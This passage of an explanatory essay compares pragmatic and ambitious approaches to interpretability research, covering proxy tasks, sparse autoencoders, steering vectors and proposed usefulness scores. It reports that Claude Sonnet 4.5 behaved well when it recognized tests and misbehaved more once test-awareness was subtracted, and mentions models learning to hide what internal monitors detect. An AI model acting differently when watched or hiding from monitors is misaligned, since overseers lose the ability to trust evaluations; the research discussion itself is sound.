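utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

A study with two groups of people could have shown whether anyone needed the indirect object circuit to predict that repeating "Mary" would cause errors. Both groups would predict which sentences will confuse the model, but only one would see the circuit. If both did equally well, the circuit would have added nothing to this prediction, even if it is correct. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that such studies are slow and expensive, and that any threshold for success on their scores will be somewhat arbitrary.

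### Judging work by its usefulness

Neel Nanda and Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team proposed a different standard in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in late 2025. They said they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and now judged their work by "proxy tasks", measurable tasks chosen so that success would be evidence of progress toward making advanced AI safe.

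Their main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behavior in tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognizing tests and behaved well when it recognized one. Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. According to a summary of a talk by Nanda (2025), *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, simple steering worked better here than more complex methods.

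The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 improving how well sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations for a given number of active features, and in hindsight could not say what a better score meant. It learned more from proxy tasks. For example, it had expected probes built on a few sparse autoencoder features to work better than other probes on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The team therefore recommends "method minimalism", which means trying prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning before anything more elaborate. It does not say that attempts at full understanding should stop, and it accepts that they might succeed with more time.

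This is a strong argument against reconstruction scores, which also failed to reveal wrong features in the tests by Korznikov and colleagues. It is a weaker argument that usefulness can replace explanation, because a practical result can depend on being right about a small part of the mechanism. For example, the conclusion about Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a causal claim that the model had behaved well because it recognized the tests. That conclusion would not follow if subtracting an unrelated vector of the same size raised the rate just as much.

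Joshi and colleagues make the related argument that success on a proxy task is informative about the real goal only if it rules out internal explanations that would produce success on the proxy but failure on the goal. They cite the same kind of result, that probes on sparse autoencoder features fail on unfamiliar data, as evidence that the training data did not determine which features would carry over. Both sides can be right, since the proxy task revealed the failure, but predicting when it will recur requires an account of the mechanism. Lan and colleagues add that claiming "it steers well" also requires defining the phrase and checking that the benchmark resembles real use.

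Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares understanding a model to using a debugger, which can expose several wrong assumptions at once, while printing a few values gives only scattered clues. He also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to know whether it will work on future models. He says ambitious work can get measurable feedback, for example by replacing a feature's activations with values simulated from its written explanation and checking whether the model still performs well. By Gao's account, every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of this kind, which leaves plenty of room for measurable progress.

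As evidence of progress, Gao compares the indirect object circuit, which has 26 heads of 64 channels each, to circuits of about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviors of roughly similar complexity. The comparison is uneven, as he acknowledges, because his team trained new sparse models instead of explaining an existing one. However, the test of the smaller circuits was demanding because it replaced everything outside the circuit with averages over all the training text. That kind of replacement made Gao and Gao's test useless in an ordinary model.

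A commenter on Gao's post objected that no one can hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that answering even one question with certainty requires ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. The commenter saw little reason to call the goal ambitious if it is only to give more reliable answers than simple methods do. Another commenter defended the ambitious goal, arguing that developers who optimize a model against a simple internal signal reward it for hiding what the signal detects.

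In 2026, researchers outside the DeepMind team also began to use usefulness as a criterion. Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), propose judging interpretability by how far its findings enable concrete decisions and interventions outside the field. The November survey by Barez and colleagues treats pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as two of six research orientations, each with its own trade-offs. One of its scores, which serves both, measures an explanation's practical value as the chance that people fix a model's error with the explanation minus the chance that they fix it without one.
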